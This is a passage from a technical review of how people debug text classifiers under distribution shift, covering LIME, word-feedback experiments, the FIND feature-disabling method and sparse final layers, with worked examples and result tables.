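or 5.5 percentage points. The margin is 4.2 points at an accuracy of 90% and 6.9 points at 50%. It holds for covariate shift, label shift and concept shift alike, since the labels come from the new source. A sample of 200 is thus enough to confirm a fall from 90% to 80%, but not one from 90% to 87%. Many of the losses over time in the previous section were only a few points. To reduce the margin to 2 points at an accuracy of 80%, a developer would need about 1,540 labels. For a class as rare as self-harm in OpenAI's traffic, 200 random texts would usually include no example at all.

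Unlabelled texts can narrow the margin somewhat. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) sets out a formula that combines the two kinds of data:

estimate = (average prediction on the unlabelled texts) + (average of true value minus prediction on the labelled texts)

The second term corrects the classifier's bias. In the earlier label-shift example, the classifier predicts positive for 34% of texts when the true share is 30%. In the labelled sample, predictions exceed true values by 4 points on average, so the corrected estimate is 30%. With 200 labels and a very large number of unlabelled texts, the margin of error is about 4.3 points, compared with 6.4 points for the labelled texts alone. If the false-positive rate doubles without the developer's knowledge, the corrected estimate is still right on average, whereas the label-shift formula would give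 a wrong estimate.

The gain is smaller for accuracy. The formula still applies if each prediction is the classifier's confidence and each true value is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the classifier is perfectly calibrated, with a confidence of 0.95 on half of the texts and 0.65 on the other half. The margin falls only from 5.5 points to 5.1, because confidence is a weak predictor of which answers are wrong. If the classifier is overconfident, the labelled sample corrects the estimate, but the margin may hardly shrink.

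The same labels can help check a repair. Suppose someone disables several features and the classifier's answer changes on 20 of the 200 texts, from wrong to right on 15 and from right to wrong on 5. Accuracy has risen by an estimated 5 points, with a margin of error of about 4.3 points. This margin is narrower than the one for either version's accuracy because both versions classified the same texts and most answers did not change.

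Choosing which texts to label can give an earlier warning. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the examples that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, then checking the original classifier on them. In their image experiments, this distinguished harmful shifts from harmless ones with far fewer labels than new images. But accuracy on such a sample doesn't estimate overall accuracy. If a tenth of new texts are of an unfamiliar type on which the classifier is 50% accurate, and it is 90% accurate on the rest, its overall accuracy is 86%, but its accuracy on the selected sample may be only 50%.

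## Experiments in which people mark irrelevant words

Word feedback, in which people mark the words that should not have counted towards a prediction, is older than editing a classifier's internal features. It requires no access to those features, and people can read a word more easily than they can interpret a number in a vector. Editing internal features is therefore worthwhile only if it restores more accuracy than word feedback or takes less effort.

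### Newsgroup posts and religion web pages

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a support vector machine to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, using 20 Newsgroups, a collection of old internet discussions. The classifier was 94.0% accurate on held-out posts, but this accuracy came partly from words in the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

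Ribeiro and colleagues tested the classifier outside its original dataset, on 819 web pages per class collected from web directories. It classified 57.3% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They also trained a second version after using search patterns to remove many of the features that would not carry over to other data.

| Classifier | Held-out newsgroup posts | Religion web pages |
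|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned by hand | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Cleaning recovered 32% of the drop from the original classifier's score on newsgroup posts, but lowered the score on those posts by 5.4 points. A developer who compared only the scores on held-out newsgroup posts would have chosen the original classifier, which did worse on the other source. The religion example in the first section, in which people disabled hidden features, used the same two sources.

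Ribeiro and colleagues then asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, which classifier would do better in the real world. Each worker saw six posts, with up to six influential words for each classifier. Most workers chose the cleaned one, often because its words had more to do with religion.

### How LIME scores words

The workers saw word scores from LIME, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It treats the classifier as a black box and explains one prediction at a time:

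1. Make thousands of variants of the text by deleting random words.
2. Run the classifier on each variant and record the probability it gives to the class in question.
3. Weight each variant by exp(−D² / σ²), where D is its distance from the original text and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from which words are present, using at most K words. Each word's coefficient is its score.

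Suppose a post contains "Posting" and "church", and the classifier gives atheism a probability of 0.90. The probability is 0.30 without "Posting", 0.95 without "church" and 0.45 without either. Weighting all four versions of the post equally gives "Posting" a score of 0.55 and "church" a score of −0.10. A reader can see from these scores that the classifier is relying on a header.

To check the scores, Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers that used at most ten words per text. LIME found more than 90% of those words on average. It is less reliable when words matter mainly in combination, because a linear model gives each word a single score.

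People can read only a few explanations, so the choice of posts matters. Ribeiro and colleagues define a word's overall importance as the square root of the sum of its absolute scores across all posts. Their procedure, submodular pick, repeatedly chooses the post that adds the most importance from words not yet shown. Once it has chosen a post whose explanation includes "Posting" and "Host", another post whose explanation includes only those two words adds nothing.

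### Three rounds of deletions

In the main experiment, ten Mechanical Turk workers each saw ten posts with ten scored words per post and marked words for deletion. The workers were not machine-learning experts and did not know that the religion web pages existed. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier once for each worker, without the words that worker had marked. They showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more workers, which produced 50 classifiers, then repeated the step to get 250.

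A chart by Ribeiro and colleagues shows that average accuracy on the web pages improved over the rounds, but they don't state the figures. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of work by three people. With submodular pick, the three people deleted about 200 words in total. They could have seen at most 300 different words, so they rejected at least two thirds of the words shown as reasons for the classifier's predictions. With randomly chosen posts, they deleted 157 words and accuracy improved less.

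Repeating the process helps because a retrained classifier can start relying on another spurious word, as in Khani and Liang's example with two spurious features. The next worker sees the new explanations and can delete that word too. Later workers also made up for poor choices by some workers in the first round.

The workers also largely agreed. Of the 200 words, 174 were selected by at least half of the workers and 68 by all of them. But header words are easy to recognise as irrelevant. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found that five of the 15 studies in their survey used 20 Newsgroups, and they report the criticism that simple preprocessing could remove many of the faults in such tests. Deleting words would help less with the fake-news corpus described earlier, where the spurious signal ran through the whole text.

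### Corrections that add up to a worse classifier

Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, found no such benefit when 25 people with machine-learning experience edited classifiers of film reviews. Each person edited a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) trained on 400 reviews. They judged 56 of the most informative words one at a time. For each word, they saw ten snippets from reviews and the classifier's F1, with and without the word, on 100 development reviews. If they called the word irrelevant, the software removed it and retrained the classifier before showing the next one.

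Participants saw an improvement on the development reviews, where average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807, but on 2,500 separate test reviews it fell from 0.774 to 0.763. Wu and colleagues report that the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), although the standard deviation they give, 0.019 across 25 people, would make it almost three standard errors in size.

Wu and colleagues call this a local decision pitfall. Each decision looks reasonable given one word and the current state of the classifier, but together the decisions do not improve the classifier. The displayed scores were also poor evidence. Removing one of about 6,460 words and phrases appeared to change F1 by 4 to 5 points on average, but most of that was probably chance, since there were only 100 development reviews and retraining a random forest is partly random.

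The participants relied mainly on their own judgement. In a statistical model of their choices, the strength of a word's emotional tone had about three times as much influence as the displayed change in F1. On average, they removed 28 of the 56 words. An earlier experiment with 100 Mechanical Turk workers, who judged words using invented scores, found almost the same pattern.

A word's tone is an unreliable guide to what the word contributes. "Oscar" is neutral in the dictionary that Wu and colleagues used to measure tone, but it can be strong praise in a film review. A harder case is "problems", which predicts a positive label in product reviews, presumably because satisfied customers write that they had no problems (Qu, Arguello and Wang, *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, 2024). Someone who sees only the word and its score might delete useful evidence. Qu and colleagues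 tested tools that show more context, such as sample reviews, recurring phrases around the word, and how often each label occurs with it.

Wu and colleagues also simulated 97,200 editing sessions with film reviews, tweets and emails, using three kinds of classifier. The simulated users chose edits by tone, by development score or by a mixture of both. None of these strategies had a reliable effect on average. Edits helped slightly with 500 labelled texts and hurt slightly with 5,000. This fits *InterActive Feature Selection*, in which Raghavan, Madani and Jones found that pointing out the most predictive words could improve a classifier in active learning, where labels are scarce and the software chooses which texts a person labels next. Their feedback came from an oracle with advance knowledge of the most predictive words.

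These results are consistent with the newsgroup experiment, because Wu and colleagues tested only on the original source. The hand-cleaned newsgroup classifier also lost accuracy on its original source and gained accuracy only on the web pages. Film reviews may also contain fewer spurious words to remove. Ravuru and Srivastava searched sentiment data for surface cues and found none that the classifiers relied on. Retraining to reduce the influence of the candidate cues did not help.

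### Marking the evidence instead

People can also mark the words that justify a label, which implies that the rest are less relevant. Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, tested this with 1,200 film reviews in which annotators had marked such evidence. They used two training methods:

- In joint training, one network learns to predict the label and to find the marked words.
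- In extract-then-classify training, one classifier scores the words in each review, a second learns from these scores and the human marks which words to keep, and a third predicts the label from the kept words alone.

They ran the same comparison on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The table gives scores for ELECTRA, a pretrained model similar in design to BERT. The first five rows show accuracy and the last two show F1, all out of 100.

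| Test texts | Labels only | Joint training | Extract, then classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, original source | 93.2 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 79.0 | 84.6 | 94.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 72.8 | 75.5 | 84.2 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 73.2 | 74.0 | 77.2 |
| Tweets | 67.5 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| Sentence pairs, original source | 96.0 | 95.0 | 85.4 |
| Sentence pairs, MNLI | 86.5 | 81.9 | 77.1 |

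Extract-then-classify training recovered 56% of the drop in score from film reviews to Amazon reviews and 111% of the drop from film reviews to Yelp reviews. A share above 100% suggests that Yelp reviews are easier to classify than film reviews, so the film-review score is a poor reference here. With BERT, the same method raised accuracy from 78.1% to 92.3% on Amazon and from 86.8% to 91.6% on Yelp, but lowered it by 2 points on tweets. None of these gains would have shown up on held-out film reviews with ELECTRA.

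For sentence pairs, the marks brought no clear gain with BERT and reduced ELECTRA's scores. Katakkar and colleagues suggest that marks do little to help a classifier learn what to ignore when almost any word can be evidence for either label. Annotators marked 21% of the distinct words in the film reviews at least once, but 80% of those in the sentence pairs. Words such as "amazing" point to the same label in most reviews, whereas "drinking water" in the second sentence of a pair supports the first if the first describes a dog drinking, and contradicts it if the dog is leaping off a boat.

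The marks may even have introduced a spurious cue. The marked words in the two sentences overlapped more when the second sentence followed from the first than when the two contradicted each other, so a classifier could learn to treat shared words as a sign that the second follows from the first.

The vocabulary explanation is plausible but rests on only two tasks. It also does not explain the differences between review sources well. About 46% of the words marked in film reviews also occur in the Amazon reviews, while 65% occur in the single sentences, and the shared words are less often associated with the same label on Amazon. Yet ELECTRA gained 11 points on Amazon and only 4 on the sentences. Katakkar and colleagues note that other researchers did improve natural language inference by using marks to guide a model's attention, so the training method matters too.

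Lee, Kadakia and colleagues (2022), in *XMD*, combine both kinds of marking. Their software shows which words influenced a prediction, and the user clicks to add or remove a word. Retraining then minimises

classification loss + distance between each marked word's importance and its target

where the target is 0 for a removed word and 1 for an added one. With one version of this penalty, a classifier trained on sentences from film reviews improved from 82.0% to 94.0% on full film reviews, from 89.0% to 94.4% on Yelp and from 89.1% to 92.3% on Amazon. These were simulated corrections, taken from an existing set of human marks, so nobody had to find the mistakes in the interface.

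Results for hate speech were less consistent. Lee and colleagues penalized the classifier for relying on names of groups, such as "muslims". When they applied the penalty to training texts that the classifier got right, accuracy on one new source rose from 88.2% to 90.1%, but on another it fell from 64.5% to 62.3%. When they applied it to texts that the classifier got wrong, accuracy fell to 86.3% on the first source and rose to 67.9% on the second. A developer without labels from the new source would not know which version to use.

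### Marks or more labels

Marking words takes time that annotators could spend on labelling. Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, cite an experiment in which marking evidence doubled the annotation time per document. In a small trial by Lee and colleagues, two graduate students took about 110 seconds per text to mark words from scratch and about 60 seconds to correct a model's proposed marks.

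Labeling a review and marking its words takes twice as long as only labeling it, so 300 marked reviews take as long as 600 unmarked ones. Katakkar and colleagues trained a support vector machine on each set. Its accuracy on Yelp reviews was 72.0% after training on the 300 marked reviews and 57.3% after training on the 600 unmarked ones. Training on 1,200 unmarked reviews gave 55.7%. In this experiment, more labels from the old source did not improve accuracy as much as the marks did, but the experiment did not test labels from the new source, which address the shift directly.

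Annotators may not have to mark every review. With joint training, ELECTRA's accuracy on Yelp was 84.5% when annotators had marked a quarter of the film reviews and 84.6% when they had marked all of them.

No one seems to have repeated the three-round deletion experiment with a current language model. Studies from 2025 test human explanations in other ways, with mixed results. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) added 99,125 human explanations of cancer diagnoses to a training set of 128,649 pathology reports. The explanations improved the classifiers when training data were plentiful but had inconsistent effects when data were scarce. Even with plentiful data, adding more reports helped more than adding explanations. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) reviews experiments with BERT-like models. Accuracy on the original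 source rose by 0.4% to 3% in some of them, but in one, guidance from human marks did not necessarily help on a new source.

Larger models can also learn from explanations written as sentences. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025), training on such explanations improved performance on unseen tasks more than training on labels alone did, especially for smaller models. Written explanations can describe relationships between words, which marks on individual words cannot, but they don't show a developer what to delete.

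### The people who give feedback

Four of the 15 studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni surveyed used simulated feedback, which leaves out people's confusion, impatience and disagreement. They therefore also collected findings about how real people respond, including some findings from outside text classification.

People understand explanations based on keywords or rules better than explanations based on similar training examples. Some do not see why the absence of a word should make a classifier more certain. People dislike giving one label after another and prefer to say what is wrong with the classifier's reasoning, but they tend to comment only on the few features that surprise them most. They are also poor at adjusting numerical weights, which is a reason to ask them only whether to keep or remove a feature.

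Explanations of a bad classifier lower people's trust in it, and studies conflict on how giving feedback affects that trust. In one study, trust recovered when people could give feedback. In another, giving feedback lowered both their trust and their estimate of the system's accuracy, whether or not the system had improved. People were most frustrated when they saw explanations but had no way to respond. Some participants expected the classifier to improve after a session even if they had given no feedback.

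Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend collecting feedback from developers or subject experts instead of the system's users where possible, and pooling judgements from several people. Pooling matters more when faults are less obvious than message headers. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), people flagged spurious concepts in image classifiers that base their decisions on named concepts. Average agreement between two people judging the same classifier was 51.4% on one dataset and 44.8% on another.

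The survey also describes an experiment in which participants who saw all of a model's internal workings were worse at detecting its flaws, probably because they had too much to take in. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest showing such details only when people ask for them.

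## FIND: crowd workers disable hidden features

In FIND (Feature Investigation and Disabling), people judge a classifier's hidden features, and the developer switches off the ones they reject. This corrects the classifier more directly than marking words, which works through its training texts. To avoid local decision pitfalls, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues show people what each feature responds to across the whole training set. The method needs only the trained classifier and its training data, so a developer can use it before seeing any text from the new source.

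### From a filter to a word cloud

The classifiers are convolutional neural networks. Each one cuts or pads each text to 150 words and replaces each word with its GloVe vector, a list of 300 numbers that stays fixed during training. It then applies 30 filters to the text, ten each for windows of two, three and four words. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers in its window by its weights, adds up the products and a bias, and replaces a negative total with zero. Its highest total in the text becomes one hidden feature. The final layer computes softmax(Wf + b) from the 30 features, as described in the first section.

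A filter's weights mean nothing to a reader, because they apply to word vectors and not to words. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues therefore trace each feature back to the text with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP takes the value of a neuron and divides it among the neuron's inputs in proportion to what each contributed. Suppose neuron k has n inputs x_j with weights w_jk, a bias b_k and an activation function g. Its value is

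x_k = g(Σ x_j w_jk + b_k)

The contribution of input j includes an equal share of the bias:

z_jk = x_j w_jk + b_k / n

If neuron k has relevance R_k, input j receives

R_j = R_k × z_jk / (ε + Σ z_jk)

where the sum runs over all the inputs and ε is a tiny number, 10⁻⁷, that prevents division by zero. The relevance of a word is the total over the 300 numbers in its vector. LRP usually starts from the classifier's output, but here it starts from a hidden feature, because the aim is to find out what the feature detects.

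In an invented example, a four-word filter scans the review "my 3 year old son loves this". The filter's highest total comes from the first four words, and its bias is −0.20.

| Word | Sum of products | Share of the bias | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| my | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| year | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.85 |
| old | 0.70 | −0.05 | 0.65 |
| Total | 2.20 | −0.20 | 2.00 |

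The feature has a value of 2, and "year" and "old" account for three quarters of it. The words "son loves this" account for none of it because the network discarded every window except the highest-scoring one.

Repeating this for every training text gives a list of phrases for each feature. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues draw the list as a word cloud, in which phrases that produce higher feature values appear in larger type. In a convolutional network, the cloud contains the phrase from each text that gave the filter its highest value. The cloud for the example would be full of phrases like "my 3 year old" and "my 5 year old".

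### The vote, the mask and the retraining

Ten Mechanical Turk workers look at each word cloud and choose which class it is relevant to, or answer that it could be either. The developer disables the feature if the majority answer differs from the class that the feature favours according to W. This rule covers both irrelevant patterns and relevant patterns that the network has linked to the wrong class.

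Suppose the example feature has the weights of f₃ in the first section, 0.8 for "positive" and −0.8 for "negative". If seven workers answer "either" and three answer "positive", the majority disagrees with the weights, and the developer disables the feature. The final layer becomes

p = softmax((W ∘ Q)f + b)

Q is a table the same size as W, and ∘ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. Every entry of Q starts at 1, and disabling feature i sets all of column i to 0.

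The developer then freezes the filters and trains the final layer again on the original training data. Take a training review with feature values (0.5, 0, 2), which contains mild praise and the "year old" phrase and has the label "positive". Before the edit, the network gave "positive" a probability of 0.985. Afterwards it gives 0.73, because only the praise counts. For one text, the gradient of the training loss with respect to a weight is

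(p_c − y_c) × Q_ci × f_i

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c and y_c is 1 for the true class and 0 for the other. For the disabled feature Q is 0, so its weights never change and it cannot return. For the praise feature in the "positive" row, the gradient is (0.73 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.13. A single step of size 1 therefore raises that weight from 1.00 to 1.13.

Retraining thus restores weight to legitimate signals, but, as Khani and Liang show, it can also strengthen spurious features that the workers missed.

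### Can people tell good features from bad ones?

Before testing repairs, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues checked that workers could judge features from word clouds. They trained networks on very little data, so that some features would be useful and others would reflect chance patterns in the sample. One task was to classify Yelp restaurant reviews as positive or negative after training on 500 reviews, and the other was to assign Amazon reviews to one of four product categories after training on 100.

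For Yelp, workers rated the sentiment of each word cloud as mostly positive, partly positive, partly negative, mostly negative or neither. An answer scored 2 if it fully agreed with the direction of the feature's weights and −2 if it fully disagreed. For the product categories, the score was the weight of the chosen class, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The researchers averaged the ten scores for each feature, sorted the 30 features by average and split them into three ranks of ten, from A (best) to C (worst). They then disabled the ranks one at a time and in pairs.

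They also tried a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads each text word by word in both directions, updating an internal state as it goes. It too produced 30 features. The table gives macro F1, averaged over three networks per task.

| Features disabled | Yelp, convolutional | Products, convolutional | Yelp, recurrent | Products, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 0.820 |
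| Rank A | 0.676 | 0.744 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| Rank B | 0.710 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.801 |
| Rank C | 0.743 | 0.821 | 0.793 | 0.817 |
| A and B | 0.599 | 0.556 | 0.763 | 0.734 |
| A and C | 0.678 | 0.669 | 0.787 | 0.754 |
| B and C | 0.705 | 0.754 | 0.769 | 0.752 |

For the convolutional networks, the workers' ranking of features predicted well how much disabling them would lower the score. Disabling the ten best-rated features lowered it by 5.6 points on Yelp and 8.5 points on the product categories. Disabling the ten worst-rated raised it by 1.1 points on Yelp and lowered it by 0.8 on the products. The rise on Yelp is weak evidence of a repair, because scores varied between the three networks with a standard deviation of about 4 points. The order of the ranks is more convincing because it was the same in both tasks.

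The workers' ranking failed for the recurrent network on Yelp, where disabling the features they rated highest lowered the score by 0.1 points, less than disabling the features in either of the other ranks. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues think the word clouds caused this. A recurrent feature can be positive or negative, so each one needed two clouds, which showed the three words per text with the most extreme relevance. Single words may not describe a feature that depends on everything read so far. The researchers suggest changing the activation function so that features are never negative and one cloud is enough.

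The recurrent features were also highly redundant. Disabling 20 of the 30 lowered macro F1 on Yelp by less than 4 points. When many features carry the same information, disabling one of them has little effect, however well people understand it.

### Newsgroups, religion pages and product reviews

In the shift experiment, the workers saw only word clouds built from the original source. The first group of networks learned to tell Christian from atheist posts using 863 examples from 20 Newsgroups, and was tested on a new source, 1,819 web pages about religion from a collection that Ribeiro and colleagues assembled. The second group learned sentiment from 3,000 Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, and was tested on 8,302 reviews of digital music, 100,000 reviews of mixed Amazon products, and Yelp reviews.

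Workers' votes disabled an average of 14.33 of the 30 features in the newsgroup networks and 6 in the clothes networks. In this table, the reference for the share of loss recovered is the unedited network's score on its original source.

| Training source | Test source | Unedited | Edited | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Newsgroup posts | 0.853 | 0.828 | – |
| Newsgroup posts | Religion web pages | 0.731 | 0.799 | 56% |
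| Clothes reviews | Clothes reviews | 0.862 | 0.856 | – |
| Clothes reviews | Music reviews | 0.695 | 0.701 | 4% |
| Clothes reviews | Mixed product reviews | 0.793 | 0.797 | 6% |

On Yelp, the unedited clothes networks scored 0.789. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues report that editing raised the average over the three new sources of reviews.

Disabling features substantially improved the religion classifiers on web pages, and the word clouds show why. Many of the phrases that the networks used as evidence of atheism contained people's names, such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider, which were common in the atheist posts but useless on web pages. Once the networks had to rely on words such as "atheists" and "science", the F1 for atheist pages rose by about 15 points from 0.567. People immediately recognise such names as spurious features, and removing them lowered the score on the newsgroups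 by only 2.5 points.

The 56% is not directly comparable with the 32% that Ribeiro and colleagues recovered by cleaning words by hand. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues removed the headers and footers of the posts before training, so their networks could not learn header words such as "Posting" and "Host". Their unedited network already scored 0.731 on the web pages, while Ribeiro and colleagues' unedited support vector machine was 57.3% accurate. The two results also use different measures. Nobody has compared word feedback and feature feedback on the same classifier with the same workers, so these experiments do not show which recovers more.

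The gains on product reviews were small. Accuracy on music reviews rose from 68.7% to 69.7%, or about 83 more correct answers in 8,302 reviews. All of the improvement in F1 came from negative reviews, where it rose from 0.640 to 0.668, while F1 for positive reviews stayed at 0.722. This fits the workers' removal of the "my … year old" feature, which had counted as evidence for "positive". Without it, the network was less likely to classify a negative review as positive.

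Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues explain the small gains by noting that most features in the clothes networks were relevant to sentiment and usually led to correct predictions even without editing. Another explanation is that much of the loss came from missing features, which cannot be added by disabling misleading ones. For example, clothes reviews don't train a network to recognise praise for a melody or a complaint about a recording.

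The gains on music and mixed products were both statistically significant at the 0.05 level under approximate randomisation. This test usually swaps the two classifiers' answers on randomly chosen test texts and checks how often chance alone produces as large a difference. With 100,000 reviews, a gain of 0.4 points can be statistically significant even though it would make no practical difference.

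### Surgeons, nurses and gendered words

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also used FIND to reduce gender bias in a classifier that predicts a person's occupation from a short biography. They used 6,387 biographies of surgeons and nurses from Bias in Bios, a dataset that De-Arteaga and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its biographies come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Because the two occupations have very different proportions of men and women, gender is a spurious feature. A network that relies on it often classifies female surgeons as nurses and male nurses as surgeons.

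The researchers measured bias with two sums. The first, the false positive equality difference, is

FPED = |FPR − FPR_male| + |FPR − FPR_female|

FPR is the false-positive rate on all texts, and the other two are the rates on texts that mention men and on texts that mention women, identified by words such as "he", "father", "she" and "aunt". A false positive here is a surgeon classified as a nurse. If this happens to 20% of female surgeons, 2% of male surgeons and 5% of all surgeons, FPED is 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18. This equals the gap between the rates for women and men, as it does whenever the overall rate lies between them. The second sum, FNED, is the same calculation for false negatives, which are nurses classified as surgeons.

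The instructions told workers not to treat gendered words as evidence for either occupation. But most workers accepted clouds with phrases such as "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students", which combined gendered and occupational words. The researchers then asked one annotator to review the clouds again and disable every feature whose prominent phrases contained a gendered word.

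They repeated both edits on an abuse detector trained on 10,144 tweets, which Waseem and Hovy had labelled for racism and sexism. Park, Shin and Fung (2018) give an example of the problem in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, where a model trained on an existing dataset classified "You are a good woman" as sexist. The table gives the results for both tasks on held-out texts from the original source.

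| Task and edit | Features disabled | FPED | FNED | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations, unedited | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Occupations, workers' majority | 11.33 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Occupations, all gendered features | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abuse, unedited | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Abuse, workers' majority | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| Abuse, all gendered features | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

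On occupations, the workers' edit reduced FPED by about a third and FNED by more than half, but lowered macro F1 by 1.6 points. The stricter rule reduced both measures further with almost no additional loss of macro F1. It disabled nearly the same number of features as the workers had, so the additional improvement must have come from which features it disabled.

On abuse detection, the workers' edit made the network more biased, which Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had not expected. They found that many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and gendered, such as "these girls are terrible", and that the workers' votes had left these features enabled. Plausibly, the edit removed other evidence, and retraining then gave more weight to the remaining features, including their response to words like "girls". Each vote to keep such a feature was reasonable, since the phrases are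 abusive. The outcome therefore resembles the local decision pitfall that FIND was supposed to prevent, except that the decisions were about features rather than words.

The stricter rule lowered FPED to 0.205, but macro F1 fell by 4 points and the F1 for abusive tweets fell from 0.682 to 0.614. The reduction in bias is also less certain than the earlier increase. The standard deviation across the three networks was 0.03 both before editing and under the stricter rule. If the runs are treated as independent, the fall from 0.232 to 0.205 is about one standard error, while the rise to 0.303 is more than three.

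The researchers also tested the abuse detectors on 18,965 comments from Wikipedia, and the workers' edit increased gender bias there too. The stricter rule reduced FNED but left FPED close to its original value of 0.052. These results are weak evidence about usable classifiers, because the F1 for abusive comments was only 0.179 before any editing.

In their later survey, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe FIND as more effective on significant faults, such as gender bias in abusive language detection, than on less obvious ones, such as the shift between types of product. The published scores match their description of product shift, where FIND recovered 4% and 6% of the loss, but not their description of abuse detection. There, the crowd's edits made the gender bias worse, and the small improvement came from one annotator applying a blunt rule to features the crowd had approved. FIND's clear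 success against gender bias was in classifying occupations.

### Missing comparisons

Each result is an average over only three networks, trained from different random starting points. That is enough to support the 6.8-point gain on the religion pages, since the standard deviation between the unedited networks was only about 1 point. It is weak evidence for the 0.6-point gain on music, where the standard deviation was also about 1 point. Knowing the gain for each network would make the comparison stronger, since each edited network started from an unedited one.

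The more serious gap is the lack of a control in which the researchers disabled random features. The newsgroup edit disabled almost half the network's features, and a classifier that uses fewer features may transfer better regardless of which ones are disabled. In the census experiment by Aaronson and colleagues, for example, moderately sparse classifiers held up best. Disabling 14 random features, retraining the final layer and repeating this 20 or 30 times would show how much of the rise to 0.799 came from the workers' judgement. Retraining the final layer with nothing disabled would show how much came from the extra training.

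The experiment with ranks fills part of this gap. Disabling ten features lowered macro F1 on Yelp from 0.732 to 0.710 on average across the three ranks, but disabling the ten that workers rated lowest raised it to 0.743. So the choice of features mattered on the original source. Nobody ran the same check on the religion pages or the music reviews.

FIND also had no oracle trained on labelled religion pages or music reviews. On the religion pages, the workers' edit would have recovered 40% of the loss if an oracle scored 0.90, and 76% if it scored 0.82.

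A single feature can mix several patterns, a limitation that more experiments would not remove. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg found this in 2018 for single convolutional filters. For example, a feature that detects "his surgical expertise" provides evidence for "surgeon" through the word "surgical", but disabling it to remove "his" also discards "surgical". Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest combining FIND with methods that train a network to keep different properties of a text in separate features. They also warn that word clouds can expose private or sensitive content from the training data to the people who judge them.

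The other obstacle is the amount of work. Having ten workers judge each of 30 word clouds takes 300 answers per network, or 50 minutes at an assumed ten seconds per answer. Judging all 768 features of BERT-base the same way would take 7,680 answers, or about 21 hours. The researchers propose judging BERT's attention heads instead, which determine which other words the model draws on when it processes a given word. BERT-base has only 144 heads, but each one affects the meaning of many words and has no simple connection to a class, so it is harder to decide what to ask workers about it.

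### Sparse final layers

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, offer an answer to the problem of numbers. They keep the trained feature extractor and replace only the final layer with one that uses very few features. For a numerical target, they choose the weights β and the baseline to minimise

(1 / 2N) Σ (prediction − target)² + λ × [(1 − α)/2 × Σ β² + α × Σ |β|]

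N is the number of training texts. The first term measures how badly the layer fits them, and the second, the elastic net penalty, grows with the size of the weights. The Σ |β| part pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero, and the Σ β² part keeps the solution stable when features are similar. Classification uses the same penalty with a different measure of fit. Wong and colleagues solve the problem for a range of λ values, from one large enough to make every weight zero to one small enough that almost none are. They then pick the sparsest layer whose accuracy on validation data is within 5% of the best.

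They tested this with BERT on sentences from film reviews and on Wikipedia comments. The table shows accuracy when the final layer uses all its features, only the five with the largest weights, or all except those five.

| Task | Ordinary layer, all | Ordinary layer, top five | Ordinary layer, all but five | Sparse layer, all | Sparse layer, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
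| Toxic comments | 83.3% | 55.4% | 57.9% | 82.5% | 82.3% |
| Obscene comments | 80.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 77.3% | 72.4% |
| Insults | 72.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 77.1% | 75.8% |

For sentiment, the classifier relied on only five features of the sparse layer, and its accuracy was about 1 point lower than with the ordinary layer. Ten workers could judge all five features in 50 answers. For insults, the sparse layer was more accurate than the ordinary one.

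When BERT used the ordinary layer, switching off the five features with the largest weights lowered accuracy on the sentiment task by only 0.2 points, because the other 763 carried the same information. Someone editing BERT directly who disabled a faulty feature among those five would probably change almost nothing. The word clouds for the ordinary layer were also misleading. One of its three most heavily weighted features for positive sentiment responded to negative words.

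Wong and colleagues tested whether sparse layers help people understand a model, but only with images. Mechanical Turk workers saw five features that a classifier used to recognise an unnamed object, then guessed which of three pictures the classifier would match most strongly to that object. They were right 63% of the time with a sparse layer and 36% with an ordinary one, compared with 33% for random guessing.

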